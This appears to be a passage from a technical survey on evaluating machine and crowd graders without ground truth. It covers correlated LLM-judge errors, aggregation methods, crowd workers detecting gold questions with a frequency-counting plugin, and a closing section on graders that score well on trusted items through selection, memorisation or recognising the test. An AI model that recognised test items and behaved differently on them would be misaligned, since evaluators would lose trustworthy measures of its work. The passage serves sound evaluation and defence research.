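A correlation of 0.1 is enough to eliminate C's lead. The estimates in every row reproduce the agreement figures exactly, so the developer can't tell from the fit that anything is wrong.

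### How far machine graders share errors

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the likelier of two explanations. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

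He measured the overlap with a formula from survey sampling. For k judges,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between two judges' errors)

If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, an average of k votes varies as much as an average of k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

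Kohli also simulated how accurate the vote would have been if the judges had kept their error rates but made their errors independently:

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

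The Dawid–Skene model did no better than a simple vote on two of the three datasets. The best single judge beat both methods on SNLI and AlphaNLI, but a developer would need labels to identify that judge.

Attempts to make the judges more independent didn't work. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the answers hardly changed the result, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Choosing the best judge from each developer left seven judges worth only 1.93 independent votes. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Repeated runs of one model are even less independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

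Larger panels don't solve the problem either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on the same three tasks and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Choosing members for their differences did help. Replacing at most two judges in a panel of the five or seven most accurate raised the paper's measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges removed were among the six most accurate but made many of the same errors as the others. Searching for these replacements also requires labels, because it involves comparing the panels' accuracy.

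### What "two effective votes" means

Kohli's formula assumes that every pair of judges is about equally correlated, but the actual correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. A second method that doesn't make this assumption gave almost the same figure, 2.16.

The formula also treats answers as dependent when a question is hard for everyone. Kohli applied it to people by drawing ten answers per question at random from the hundred available, and the ten were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Since he drew the answers independently, the whole shortfall comes from some questions being harder than others. The models still did much worse than the people, but they should be judged against the people's 4.0 to 5.8 votes rather than against ten.

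*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a general version of this objection, arguing that the amount of excess agreement one finds between models depends on how much one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. Kohli tried to account for difficulty by grouping questions by how much people had disagreed about them. When he shuffled each judge's errors within these groups, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so human disagreement explains little of it. This test may miss some shared difficulty, though, because a question that is easy for people can be hard for every language model.

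Error correlations in forecasting studies also need careful interpretation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. It defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, because the outcome is the same for both. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that the models share mistakes.

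The cause of correlated errors makes no difference to agreement-based scoring. Hard questions violate the Dawid–Skene model's assumption of independence just as shared training data does. The cause does matter to a developer choosing a remedy, because replacing a judge can't make a hard question easier.

How many votes a panel counts for also depends on what one wants from it. Li and colleagues compared their 32 judges with people drawn at random from the same hundred. The judges' mix of answers matched the full human mix about as well as the answers of 2.3 to 3.8 people did. By a measure of how varied their errors were, the judges were equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people.

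### Modelling the dependence

Instead of looking for independent graders, a developer can use a statistical model that allows for shared errors. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this with a model that physicists developed for magnets. If v<sub>j</sub> is 1 when grader j passes an answer and 0 when it rejects it, then for a given true answer

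probability of the verdicts ∝ exp(∑<sub>j</sub> h<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub> + ∑<sub>j<k</sub> W<sub>jk</sub>v<sub>j</sub>v<sub>k</sub>)

Here h<sub>j</sub> sets how readily grader j passes answers, and W<sub>jk</sub> is positive if graders j and k tend to pass the same ones. If every W is zero, the graders are independent and this is the Dawid–Skene model for yes-or-no verdicts.

In the simpler version, W is the same for correct and incorrect answers, and the best decision is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the overlap. In the fuller version, W can differ between the two, so the pattern of agreement is also evidence. Suppose graders usually reject an incorrect answer by a modest majority, but nearly all of them pass a correct answer or, less often, nearly all reject it. A near-unanimous rejection would then suggest that the answer is correct. Balasubramanian and colleagues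 prove that in such a case a method that assumes independence keeps making errors no matter how many graders it has, even if each grader is better than chance.

Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three graders, two of which nearly always vote alike. One of those two rejects an answer, and the other two graders pass it. If we use each grader's true error rates but assume the graders are independent, the probability that the answer is correct is 96.8%. Including the true dependence lowers it to 3.8%, because this split is 25 times likelier for an incorrect answer than for a correct one. The example is extreme because the split occurs on only about one answer in 400, and the two similar graders are wrong more often than right.

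Their experiments used ten judges and no labels for fitting. The judges assessed whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was factually correct:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same W | Ising, separate W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
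| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The weighted vote is the Dawid–Skene-type baseline, and the Ising models beat it by six to ten points. Kohli argues that no weighting scheme could make his panel worth three independent votes, but his formula describes a plain average of the votes, so it doesn't limit what a model can learn from their pattern. He didn't test Ising models, and Balasubramanian and colleagues didn't use his datasets, so nobody knows how much of his gap such a model would close.

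The method assumes that pairwise links capture all the dependence, and it has many more unknowns to estimate. If we extend Walter and Irwig's count from the previous section, three graders provide 7 independent numbers, but the simpler Ising model has 10 unknowns and the fuller one 13. The simpler model needs at least four graders and the fuller one at least five, so neither would help the developer in the opening example. The proofs also assume that the model's parameters are known, but in practice an approximate algorithm has to estimate them. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest checking the results on a small labelled set.

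### Separating quality from length

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, look for the cause of the shared errors. Language models often prefer longer answers, for example, so several judges may overrate the same long, wrong answer. Length is then a *confounder*, something other than quality that influences many judges' scores. CARE tries to separate the two without labels:

1. Measure how the judges' scores vary together across the answers.
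2. Split this pattern into direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many judges at once.
3. Treat the strongest hidden factor as quality and the others as confounders.
4. Estimate each answer's quality, giving more weight to judges whose scores follow the quality factor closely.

This version, CARE-SVD, is for numerical scores. For yes-or-no verdicts and preferences, CARE-Tensor sorts the judges into three groups that are roughly independent once quality and the confounder are fixed. It then uses the joint behaviour of the three groups, much as the method at the start of this section uses that of three graders.

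Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 public datasets with 11 to 20 small models as judges. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores, on average 12.75% below a majority vote and 17.37% below a simple average. Their headline figure, an error reduction of up to 26.8%, comes from comparing CARE with a majority vote on one dataset. A simple average was already much better than the vote on that dataset, and CARE's error was only 9% lower than the average's.

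The other six datasets concern toxicity or which of two texts people preferred:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better response | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer response | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP (forum replies) | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
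| Summaries | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat both older methods on all six datasets, with an average lead of about 8 points over majority vote and 11 over Dawid–Skene. On the two PKU datasets, Dawid–Skene scored about 15 points below majority vote. We would expect this if Dawid–Skene trusted a group of judges with shared errors, but the figures don't prove that this was the cause.

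In step 3, CARE assumes that the strongest hidden factor is quality. If length influences the judges more than quality does, CARE will rank the answers by length. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer who doubts the assumption should use a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor. The theory behind CARE-SVD also requires the hidden factors to be independent of one another. That condition fails if better answers tend to be longer, although the method tolerates small violations.

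Another test used wrong answers that contained little more than a phrase such as "Thought process:". Majority vote among the judges passed 67.4% of these, and CARE-Tensor passed none. CARE-Tensor helped less when the answer was "Solution", passing 37.1% compared with 55.8% for majority vote. The test included no correct answers for comparison.

### Were human crowds ever independent?

Crowd workers also share errors. The students who priced household items in Liu's study all tended to guess too low, and the workers who judged search results shared a bias towards "Not Matching". Workers can also copy from one another, or one person can run several accounts. Crowd workers share errors to a lesser degree than machine graders do, but they may be losing that advantage because many of them now use language models to do the work.

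*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey with 50 participants on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk, all in the United States and with approval rates above 98%. Detection checks flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants as using language models. The paper also found closely related internet addresses, which may mean that participants were working together, among 40.8% of those on Mechanical Turk and none on Prolific. The samples are small and a flag isn't proof, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. A high approval rate didn't keep the flagged workers out.

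The rate of language model use on Prolific may be higher than the reported 8%. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Veselovsky and colleagues in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. Both figures come from surveys, and the rates may differ for labelling tasks, where a worker only has to pick an answer.

Two workers who paste every question into the same model are like graders A and B. If the model is right 70% of the time and an honest worker is right 80% of the time, the three-grader method rates the honest worker lowest. A requester who blocks people for disagreeing with the majority would block the honest worker.

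Labellers who copy a model's verdicts can also spoil a trusted set. Suppose a machine grader is right 80% of the time, and a third of the "human" labels were copied from its verdicts. If the other labels are all correct, the grader agrees with 80% of them and with all of the copied ones, so its measured accuracy is 87%. More labels from the same group of labellers would make this figure more precise but no more accurate. A developer therefore needs to know how the labellers worked as well as who they were.

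### Medical tests without a gold standard

Medical researchers, who often have no reliable standard to compare a test with, have dealt with shared errors for decades. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons why diagnostic tests err together. They may measure the same substance in the body, or they may all detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. Ignoring shared errors biases estimates of the tests' accuracy and of how common the disease is.

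It is sometimes reasonable to assume that errors are independent. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of tests for a gene variant, found no convincing evidence of correlated errors between laboratory methods. It notes that positive correlation among all the tests would make both sensitivity and specificity look too high. With more than three tests, researchers can add correlations to the model and see whether the fit improves.

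A better fit may not show which model is right. In 2004, the biostatisticians Albert and Dodd used simulations to examine models with different kinds of dependence. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of this work, reports that the models gave substantially different estimates of sensitivity, specificity and the share of people with the disease. With ten or fewer tests, it was usually very hard to tell from the data which kind of dependence was present. In *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, Asselineau, Perez and colleagues (2016) warn of the same inconsistency in evaluating tests for *Campylobacter*, a cause of food poisoning. They add that researchers rarely check for it thoroughly.

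In the opening example, suppose the developer realises that A and B are copies of each other and allows for it. They still agree with C on 62% of the answers, which fits accuracies of 70% for the pair and 80% for C, 80% for the pair and 70% for C, or 62% for the pair and 100% for C equally well. Allowing for the copying removes the false result of 100%, but the verdicts alone can't determine which accuracies are correct.

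Albert and Dodd later studied a *partial gold standard* (2008), in which researchers establish the true condition of some patients and use a model for the rest. The verified cases help researchers choose between models that fit the test results equally well. In the example, 100 labels would rule out the alternatives with C at 70% and at 100%, unless the sample were unusually unlucky.

### What the trusted set should contain

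A developer who uses several graders needs to measure how often they are wrong together as well as how often each is wrong, so all the graders should judge the same trusted items. For each pair, the developer can compare the number of items that both got wrong with the number expected from their separate error rates. Kohli's estimate of the effective votes stabilised with about 200 labelled items.

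The set also has to include answers on which every grader agrees. The comparison of o3 with math-verify left these out. In Kohli's MNLI data, the nine judges disagreed on 681 questions, and the majority was wrong on about 251 of them. The judges agreed on the other 319 questions, but were all wrong on 29 of those. If their errors had been independent, even one unanimous error would have been unlikely.

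An expert can therefore test for shared errors by checking a small sample of unanimous verdicts. If 9% of these verdicts are wrong, as on MNLI, a random sample of 50 has a 99% chance of containing at least one mistake. If the judges' errors were independent, the chance would be about 1%.

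## How did crowd workers learn to spot gold questions, and what followed?

Trusted answers can expose errors that several graders share. But a worker's score on gold questions reflects the rest of their work only if they treat gold and ordinary questions the same way, and crowd workers had a good reason not to.

### What a worker gained by knowing

Gold questions often decided who could start a job and who could stay, as at CrowdFlower. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) reports that when a platform removes a worker for missing too many gold questions, it typically discards all of that worker's answers and has others redo the work. A mistake on an ordinary question had no such consequence, because the requester didn't know the right answer.

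In the search job described earlier, a worker who could tell which five of the 25 results were gold could judge only those carefully, click anything for the other 20, and earn the same pay for about a fifth of the effort.

Ipeirotis objected that even workers who can't recognise gold may have little reason to do better than the pass mark. Someone capable of 95% accuracy can work faster, drop to 80%, and usually still keep a job with a 70% threshold. But money isn't every worker's only motive, and Ipeirotis also describes workers who score 92% and want to know what they did wrong because they want 100%.

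### A payment rule based on gold

A requester can give workers a reason to exceed the pass mark by making their pay depend on every gold answer. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a rule of this kind for jobs in which workers can skip a question by choosing "I'm not sure". The requester first picks a threshold T and wants workers to answer only when their confidence is above it. After the job, the requester marks the G gold questions and pays

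payment = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × T<sup>G</sup> × s<sub>1</sub> × s<sub>2</sub> × … × s<sub>G</sub>

Each s is the score for one gold question: 1/T for a correct answer, 1 for a skipped question and 0 for a wrong answer. With T = 1/2, three gold questions, a minimum payment of zero and a maximum of 80 cents, the payment starts at 10 cents, doubles with each correct gold answer and falls to zero if any is wrong.

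Suppose a worker thinks an answer has probability p of being right. Giving that answer multiplies the expected payment by p × (1/T) + (1 − p) × 0, or p/T, while skipping the question leaves it unchanged. Answering therefore raises the expected payment only if p is greater than T. Because the worker doesn't know which questions are gold, the same reasoning applies to all of them.

Adding up rewards can create the same incentive. In the example, the requester could pay 26.7 cents for each correct gold answer, 13.3 cents for each skipped one and nothing for a wrong one. The two rules differ in what they pay on average:

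| Worker | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80 cents | 80 cents |
| 90% likely to be right on each question | 58 cents | 72 cents |
| Skips everything | 10 cents | 40 cents |
| Guesses on yes-or-no questions | 10 cents | 40 cents |

Shah and Zhou prove that, of all the rules that give workers this incentive, theirs pays the least to people who guess or skip everything. They also prove it is the only such rule with a property they call "no free lunch", which means that workers who get every gold question they attempt wrong receive the minimum payment.

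The proof explains why one mistake costs so much. Under any rule with the right incentive, a worker whose confidence is exactly T must expect the same payment from answering as from skipping:

T × payment if correct + (1 − T) × payment if wrong = payment if skipped

Suppose the minimum payment is zero, and a worker gets one gold question wrong and skips another. "No free lunch" sets the payment at zero. According to the equation, the payments for answering the skipped question correctly and incorrectly must then also average zero. Neither can be negative, so both are zero, and a correct answer can't make up for the wrong one. The same argument applies to any number of gold questions.

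When there are many gold questions, the rule often denies careful workers the full payment. With ten gold questions, a worker who answers all of them and has a 90% chance of being right on each gets the full payment 35% of the time and the minimum otherwise. Shah and Zhou reply that workers do tens to hundreds of small tasks a day, so their earnings soon approach the average.

Shah and Zhou tried the rule in nine jobs on Mechanical Turk, from labelling images to transcribing speech, with 35 workers per job under each payment scheme. The comparison group couldn't skip questions and earned a fixed amount per correct answer. Under the new rule, workers made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and the total cost was usually the same or lower. After a majority vote, the error rate was lower in most cases, often by half or more. The skip option and the payment rule were introduced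 together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Shah and Zhou call these results preliminary because workers who see a rule for only a few minutes may not fully understand it.

The guarantees assume that workers can't tell which questions are gold. If they can, careful work on the other questions earns them nothing. Knowing which questions are gold is also worth more under the multiplying rule than under the adding rule. For a worker who would otherwise guess, but who can identify the three gold questions and has a 90% chance of getting each one right, it is worth an extra 48 cents under the multiplying rule and 32 cents under the adding rule.

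### Reused gold at CrowdFlower

On CrowdFlower, Oleson and colleagues saw overall accuracy fall from 97% to 85% over four jobs that reused the same gold questions, as one group of workers learned them. That is a fivefold rise in the error rate. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy would fall that far if about a quarter of all answers became random guesses. Workers' scores on the gold questions would not reveal the decline, because people who have learned those questions pass them. Because these were observations of live jobs, other differences between the jobs may have contributed to the fall.

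CrowdFlower's feedback on missed gold questions made the gold easier to learn, because it gave away the answer key one item at a time.

Ipeirotis tried feedback that didn't reveal which questions were gold. Bad answers led to delays, error pages and images that failed to load, while good answers led to faster loading and more varied work. The delays were random to make it harder for workers to connect them with a particular answer. Spammers soon left, good workers stayed, and 15% of the spammers began to submit good work. His slides don't give the number of workers, so it is hard to judge how reliable that percentage is. The delays didn't affect automated programs.

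### Finding gold by counting

Workers who pool what they have seen can find gold questions without feedback. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, pointed out that a requester with a small gold set has to show the same gold questions to many workers. An ordinary question appears only as many times as the requester wants answers to it, so a question that comes up unusually often is probably gold.

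Their example is a job with 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 gold ones, run with CrowdFlower's default settings. Three workers answer each ordinary question. Every worker starts with a quiz of ten gold questions and then gets pages with nine ordinary questions and one gold question. Nobody sees the same gold question twice. If all workers complete the same number of pages, these settings lead to the following:

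| Pages per worker after the quiz | Workers needed | Times each ordinary question appears | Times each gold question appears, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 3 | 73 |
| 3 | 222 | 3 | 29 |
| 9 | 74 | 3 | 14 |

When workers leave early, most of the repetition comes from the quiz. If each worker completes only one page, workers see gold questions about 7,300 times in total, including about 6,700 times in the quiz.

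Checco and colleagues designed a browser plugin that would do the counting for workers:

1. The plugin removes anything that identifies the worker and splits the page into separate questions.
2. It turns each question into a *simhash*, a short code that comes out similar for similar texts. It sends the codes to a shared server, without the questions or the worker's answers.
3. The server groups similar codes and counts how often each group has appeared.
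4. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the counts, one for ordinary questions and one for gold, and calculates the probability that each question is gold.

The plugin gives no signal until it has at least 30 samples and two curves fit the counts better than one. A machine grader that judges each item separately can't count repeats this way, though it may identify trusted items by other means.

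Checco and colleagues used a simpler rule to estimate how quickly workers could find the gold questions. It counts a gold question as recognised once workers have reported it at least four times, which is more often than any ordinary question can appear in this job. They report a recognition probability above 99.9% after 50 workers, even if each does very little work.

That figure looks too high for the rule they describe. A worker who completes the quiz and one page sees 11 of the 100 gold questions, so the chance that at least four of 50 such workers have seen a particular gold question is about 81%. Reaching 99.9% would take about 115 workers. The difference helps the requester little, because the job needs 667 workers at that pace and most of it would still remain.

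Recognition is much slower when there is more gold and workers stay longer. In the same model, if more than 16% of questions are gold and each worker answers 30 questions, the probability of recognising a gold question is still below 20% after a quarter of the work.

### Simulations on real jobs

Checco and colleagues then replayed the logs of two real jobs in which workers classified sentences from political texts. The gold questions looked the same as the others, so only their frequency could reveal them.

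In the simulation, workers did their normal work until the plugin had enough data, then spent time only on questions that were at least 50% likely to be gold. They answered the gold questions the plugin flagged with the same accuracy as in the real job, and guessed at random on any the plugin missed.

The first job had 336 workers and 29,594 answers. It was a difficult target, because 12.4% of its 2,700 questions were gold and ten workers had answered each ordinary question. The researchers also tested easier versions by removing some of the gold or some of the answers. Workers' average accuracy stayed above the 70% threshold in every version. When the researchers cut the gold to 4.4% or the answers per ordinary question to four, the time per page fell to as little as a fifth of the original once the plugin had gathered enough data.

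The second job had 230 workers and 76,183 answers. Gold made up 4.3% of its questions, and each question had five answers. The time per page fell by about half, and accuracy fell by 4% but again did not drop below 70%.

The simulation scores workers on gold questions, so these accuracy figures are what the platform would have measured. The damage to the ordinary answers would have been much greater. A worker who answers two questions on a page of ten, one of them the gold question, gives a genuine answer to only one of the nine ordinary questions. In the second job, a worker who answers half the page would give genuine answers to about four of the nine.

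Both simulations assume that every worker colludes. If only 10% did, they would at best finish the job with about as much information as a fully colluding crowd has after a tenth of it, and they would save almost no time. A small group can make up for its size if the requester reuses the gold, as in the four jobs at CrowdFlower, because the group gets more chances to see each gold question.

The plugin finds gold questions but doesn't answer them. Software can also answer *attention checks*, which are survey questions such as "please click on the answer Agree". In *Attention Please* (2020), Pei, Mayer and colleagues built a program that answered 75.65% of them correctly. Attention checks are usually easier to automate than gold questions because they often contain their own answers.

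### What real workers did with the plugin

The simulated workers took every shortcut available. To test whether real people would too, Checco, Bates and Demartini ran an experiment with 244 workers from 46 countries, reported in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020). The workers read customer reviews of shoes and clothes and decided whether each mentioned a size problem, a fit problem, or neither. Every page had five questions, one of them gold.

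The researchers split the workers among three versions of the job. One version had no plugin. In another, the plugin marked every gold question. In the last, it marked a third of the gold questions with 99% confidence and another third with 10% confidence, and missed the rest. Because the researchers controlled these signals, the experiment tested how workers reacted to the plugin, not how well it found gold questions.

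| | No plugin | All gold marked |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy per page | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy on gold questions | 81.9% | 86.9% |
| Accuracy on ordinary questions | 65.9% | 89.0% |
| Accuracy on ordinary questions after the third page | 63.6% | 92.3% |

Workers who could see which questions were gold spent more time on them without neglecting the others. Their total time per page was about the same as without the plugin. With the unreliable plugin, neither time nor accuracy differed significantly from the results without one, which Checco and colleagues attribute to workers not trusting its signals.

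The researchers suggest that accuracy rose because workers no longer had to worry about a hidden test. That is possible, but the design allows other explanations for why nobody took the obvious shortcut. The requester had supplied the plugin and explained it in the instructions, so workers may have assumed that someone would check how they used it. They also had little time to learn to exploit it, because the researchers planned 1,500 answers in all, or about six per worker, whereas workers in the first simulated job completed an average of 8.7 pages of ten questions. Ignoring four short reviews would also have saved them very little time.

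The improvement may be partly an accident of the comparison group. In a pilot run without the plugin, workers got 89.7% of the ordinary questions right, almost the same as the 89.0% in the group with marked gold. The comparison group, also without the plugin, got only 65.9% right, so it may have been unusually weak. Its results are also hard to reconcile. Given its accuracies on ordinary and gold questions, a page with four ordinary questions and one gold question should average about 69%, well below the reported 79.4%, unless the reported average includes the opening quiz.

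The figures for later pages come from even less data, because few people can have got past the third page at six answers per worker. Checco and colleagues recommend following the same workers for longer.

The experiment is therefore some evidence that workers who can see which questions are gold don't always neglect the others, at least in a short job run by researchers. It is weak evidence about workers who find gold questions with their own tool and can profit from it day after day. The fall from 97% to 85% at CrowdFlower is a better guide to that situation, although it involved only one group of workers.

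### Making gold harder to find

The most direct remedy is to write more gold questions, so that each one appears less often. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold from 4.4% to 12.4% in their example would add 54% to the cost of the crowd's work, because experts who write gold cost more than four times as much as the crowd. Even 12.4% wouldn't hide the gold completely. In the job with 2,000 ordinary questions and nine pages per worker, the requester would need about 470 gold questions instead of 100 for each one to appear only three times.

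Collecting more answers to each ordinary question also narrows the gap, but the requester has to pay for every extra answer. Checco and colleagues consider the benefit rather limited.

They also tested a method that costs nothing, in which the platform always showed the gold question that had appeared least often instead of choosing one at random, and never repeated one to the same worker. In a simulation on the first job, this changed accuracy by less than 2.5% and time by a few seconds, and neither difference was statistically significant. The result isn't surprising, because the method spreads appearances more evenly across the gold questions but doesn't change how often the average one appears.

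Keeping workers on the job longer makes each gold question appear less often, because fewer workers have to take the quiz. In the example, going from one page per worker to nine cuts a gold question's average number of appearances from 73 to 14, without adding any new gold questions. Checco and colleagues favour this approach, since experienced workers may also do better work. They see hidden gold questions as surveillance that damages trust, and want platforms to rely more on lasting relationships with workers and fair ways to settle disputes.

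Generated gold could prevent exact repeats, but the questions would have to differ substantially from one another, because the plugin groups questions that differ only slightly, such as arithmetic problems with different numbers. Checco and colleagues claim that their attack is robust to generated gold, but they also call gold with sufficiently different codes an "ideal solution". Their simulations don't resolve this, because both jobs repeated a fixed set of gold questions. CrowdFlower's method of altering many different real cases may produce enough variety, but nobody in these studies tested it against the plugin. A platform could also display every question as an image so that the plugin couldn't read the text, but the platform would have to rebuild much of its system.

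### Comparing gold with ordinary work

A requester can also look for workers who behave differently on gold and ordinary questions. Time spent on each question is an obvious clue, but Checco and colleagues warn that using it can penalise honest people who work quickly or who take extra care when they recognise a test. Workers who want to avoid detection can keep several tasks open at once, so that they seem to spend as long on ordinary questions as on gold ones.

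Agreement with other workers is harder to fake. If two honest workers are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of them. Someone who answers the gold questions carefully and flips a coin for the rest agrees with an honest worker on only 50% of the ordinary questions. Over 50 shared ordinary questions, that is about 25 agreements instead of 41, a gap too large to explain by chance.

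Colluding workers can get around this by agreeing on a rule, such as always choosing the first option, so that they all give the same answer to each ordinary question. If a third of the workers did this and three people answered each question, the colluders would form a majority on about 26% of the questions. The requester could notice that they chose the first option much more often on ordinary questions than on gold. But a different rule, such as choosing by whether the question has an odd or even number of words, would spread their answers over both options, and the requester would not see this difference.

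Requesters can avoid this problem by choosing the test questions after the work is finished. The requester draws a random sample of ordinary questions, has an expert answer them, and scores the workers on those. Workers can't recognise the test questions because nobody has chosen them yet. In the example with nine pages per worker, gold tests each worker 19 times. To test them as often with a later sample, an expert would have to answer about 470 of the 2,000 questions, since each one tests three workers. The gold set needed only 100. Gold needs fewer expert answers because the requester can use each question many times, but this repetition also lets workers identify the gold questions.

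## How can a machine grader do well on trusted items and badly elsewhere?

A crowd worker who learns which questions are gold can answer those carefully and guess the rest. A machine grader isn't paid, and it usually judges each item with no memory of earlier ones, but it can still grade a trusted set much better than ordinary answers. The developer may have chosen the grader because it did well on that set (*selection*). The trusted items may have been in its training data (*memorisation*). Or the grader may judge the items differently because something about them marks them as a test (*recognition*).

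A grader that recognises trusted items is like a worker who spots gold questions. Memorisation resembles how CrowdFlower workers learned the gold questions that the platform reused. Selection has only a weak human counterpart. A requester who keeps the workers with the best gold scores will keep some who were merely lucky, but doesn't rewrite a worker's instructions twenty times and keep the version that scored highest, as a developer might with a grader's prompt.

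### Choosing a grader on the set that certifies it

Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts for a grader, and each prompt would grade 80% of answers correctly in the long run. On 100 trusted items, each prompt's score has a standard error of 4 points, so most scores fall between 72% and 88%. If the scores are independent, the highest of the 20 will average about 87%. A developer who adopts that prompt and reports 87% has a grader that is right 80% of the time. With 400 trusted items, the highest score would average about 84%.

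Real prompts usually run on the same model and the same items, so they tend to get the same ones wrong. If their scores had a correlation of 0.75, the inflation would be about 3.6 points instead of 7. The same inflation occurs when a developer adjusts a pass threshold or the weights given to several graders, and a computer search may try thousands of settings.

The standard remedy is to split the trusted items into a *tuning set*, for choosing among prompts, and a *test set*, for scoring the chosen prompt. On 100 test items that weren't used to choose it, that prompt would average 80%, with a margin of about 8 points either way. Splitting the items leaves fewer labels in each set.

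Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, followed this procedure. They needed a judge to rate how faithfully a generated text matched the facts in its input. They labelled 540 texts by hand and revised the judge's prompt until DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview agreed better with those labels. Then they tested five judges, all with the final prompt, on 108 further texts:

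| Judge | Agreement on the 540 tuning texts | Agreement on the 108 test texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

The figures are a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Only DeepSeek, the model used for tuning, did much worse on the new texts, which is what selection would produce. The test texts can't simply have been harder, because the other judges did about as well as before. But with only 108 texts, the fall in DeepSeek's rate of exact matches from 54.8% to 48.1% could be chance.

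The study tested whether models are less faithful to inputs that contradict what they learned in training, and the choice of judge affected the main result. The penalty for false inputs was 0.177 points on a five-point scale when DeepSeek graded the outputs, and 0.049 when Kimi graded the same outputs.

A test set stays useful only as long as its results don't influence the grader. Suppose a developer requires 85% on 100 test items before using a grader, and revises any grader that fails. A grader with a true accuracy of 80% has a 13% chance of passing on the first attempt. If the revisions don't change its accuracy but each version's score is independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 50% after five attempts and 75% after ten. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which studies shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, counts repeated queries to one held-out set as a form of leakage, even though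 no individual item reaches the model. A developer can limit the damage by counting the attempts and reserving some labels for a single final test.

### Trusted items in the training data

Memorisation also inflates a grader's score on trusted items. If a grader is right on 80% of new items but has learned the labels of 30% of a trusted set, it will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 86%, on that set.

*Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that the team behind RewardBench, a public test for *reward models*, warned the Skywork researchers that their training data might contain some of the test's prompts. Reward models are machine graders trained on pairs of responses to give the better one a higher score. A search for shared runs of more than seven words found 5,402 overlapping prompts in a dataset of 80,000 pairs. The researchers removed most of them and retrained their models, and the scores went up, so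 there is no sign that the overlap had inflated the earlier results. A shared prompt may come with different responses or a different preferred answer, so it may teach a reward model little about the test.

Searching for shared words misses paraphrased items, as *BAITBENCH* notes, and it requires the training data, which many developers of language models don't release. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an alternative for models whose training data isn't available. Researchers change the test questions slightly, for instance by altering the numbers in a mathematics problem, and see whether scores fall. A fall is a reason to suspect that the model saw the originals, but it doesn't prove it.

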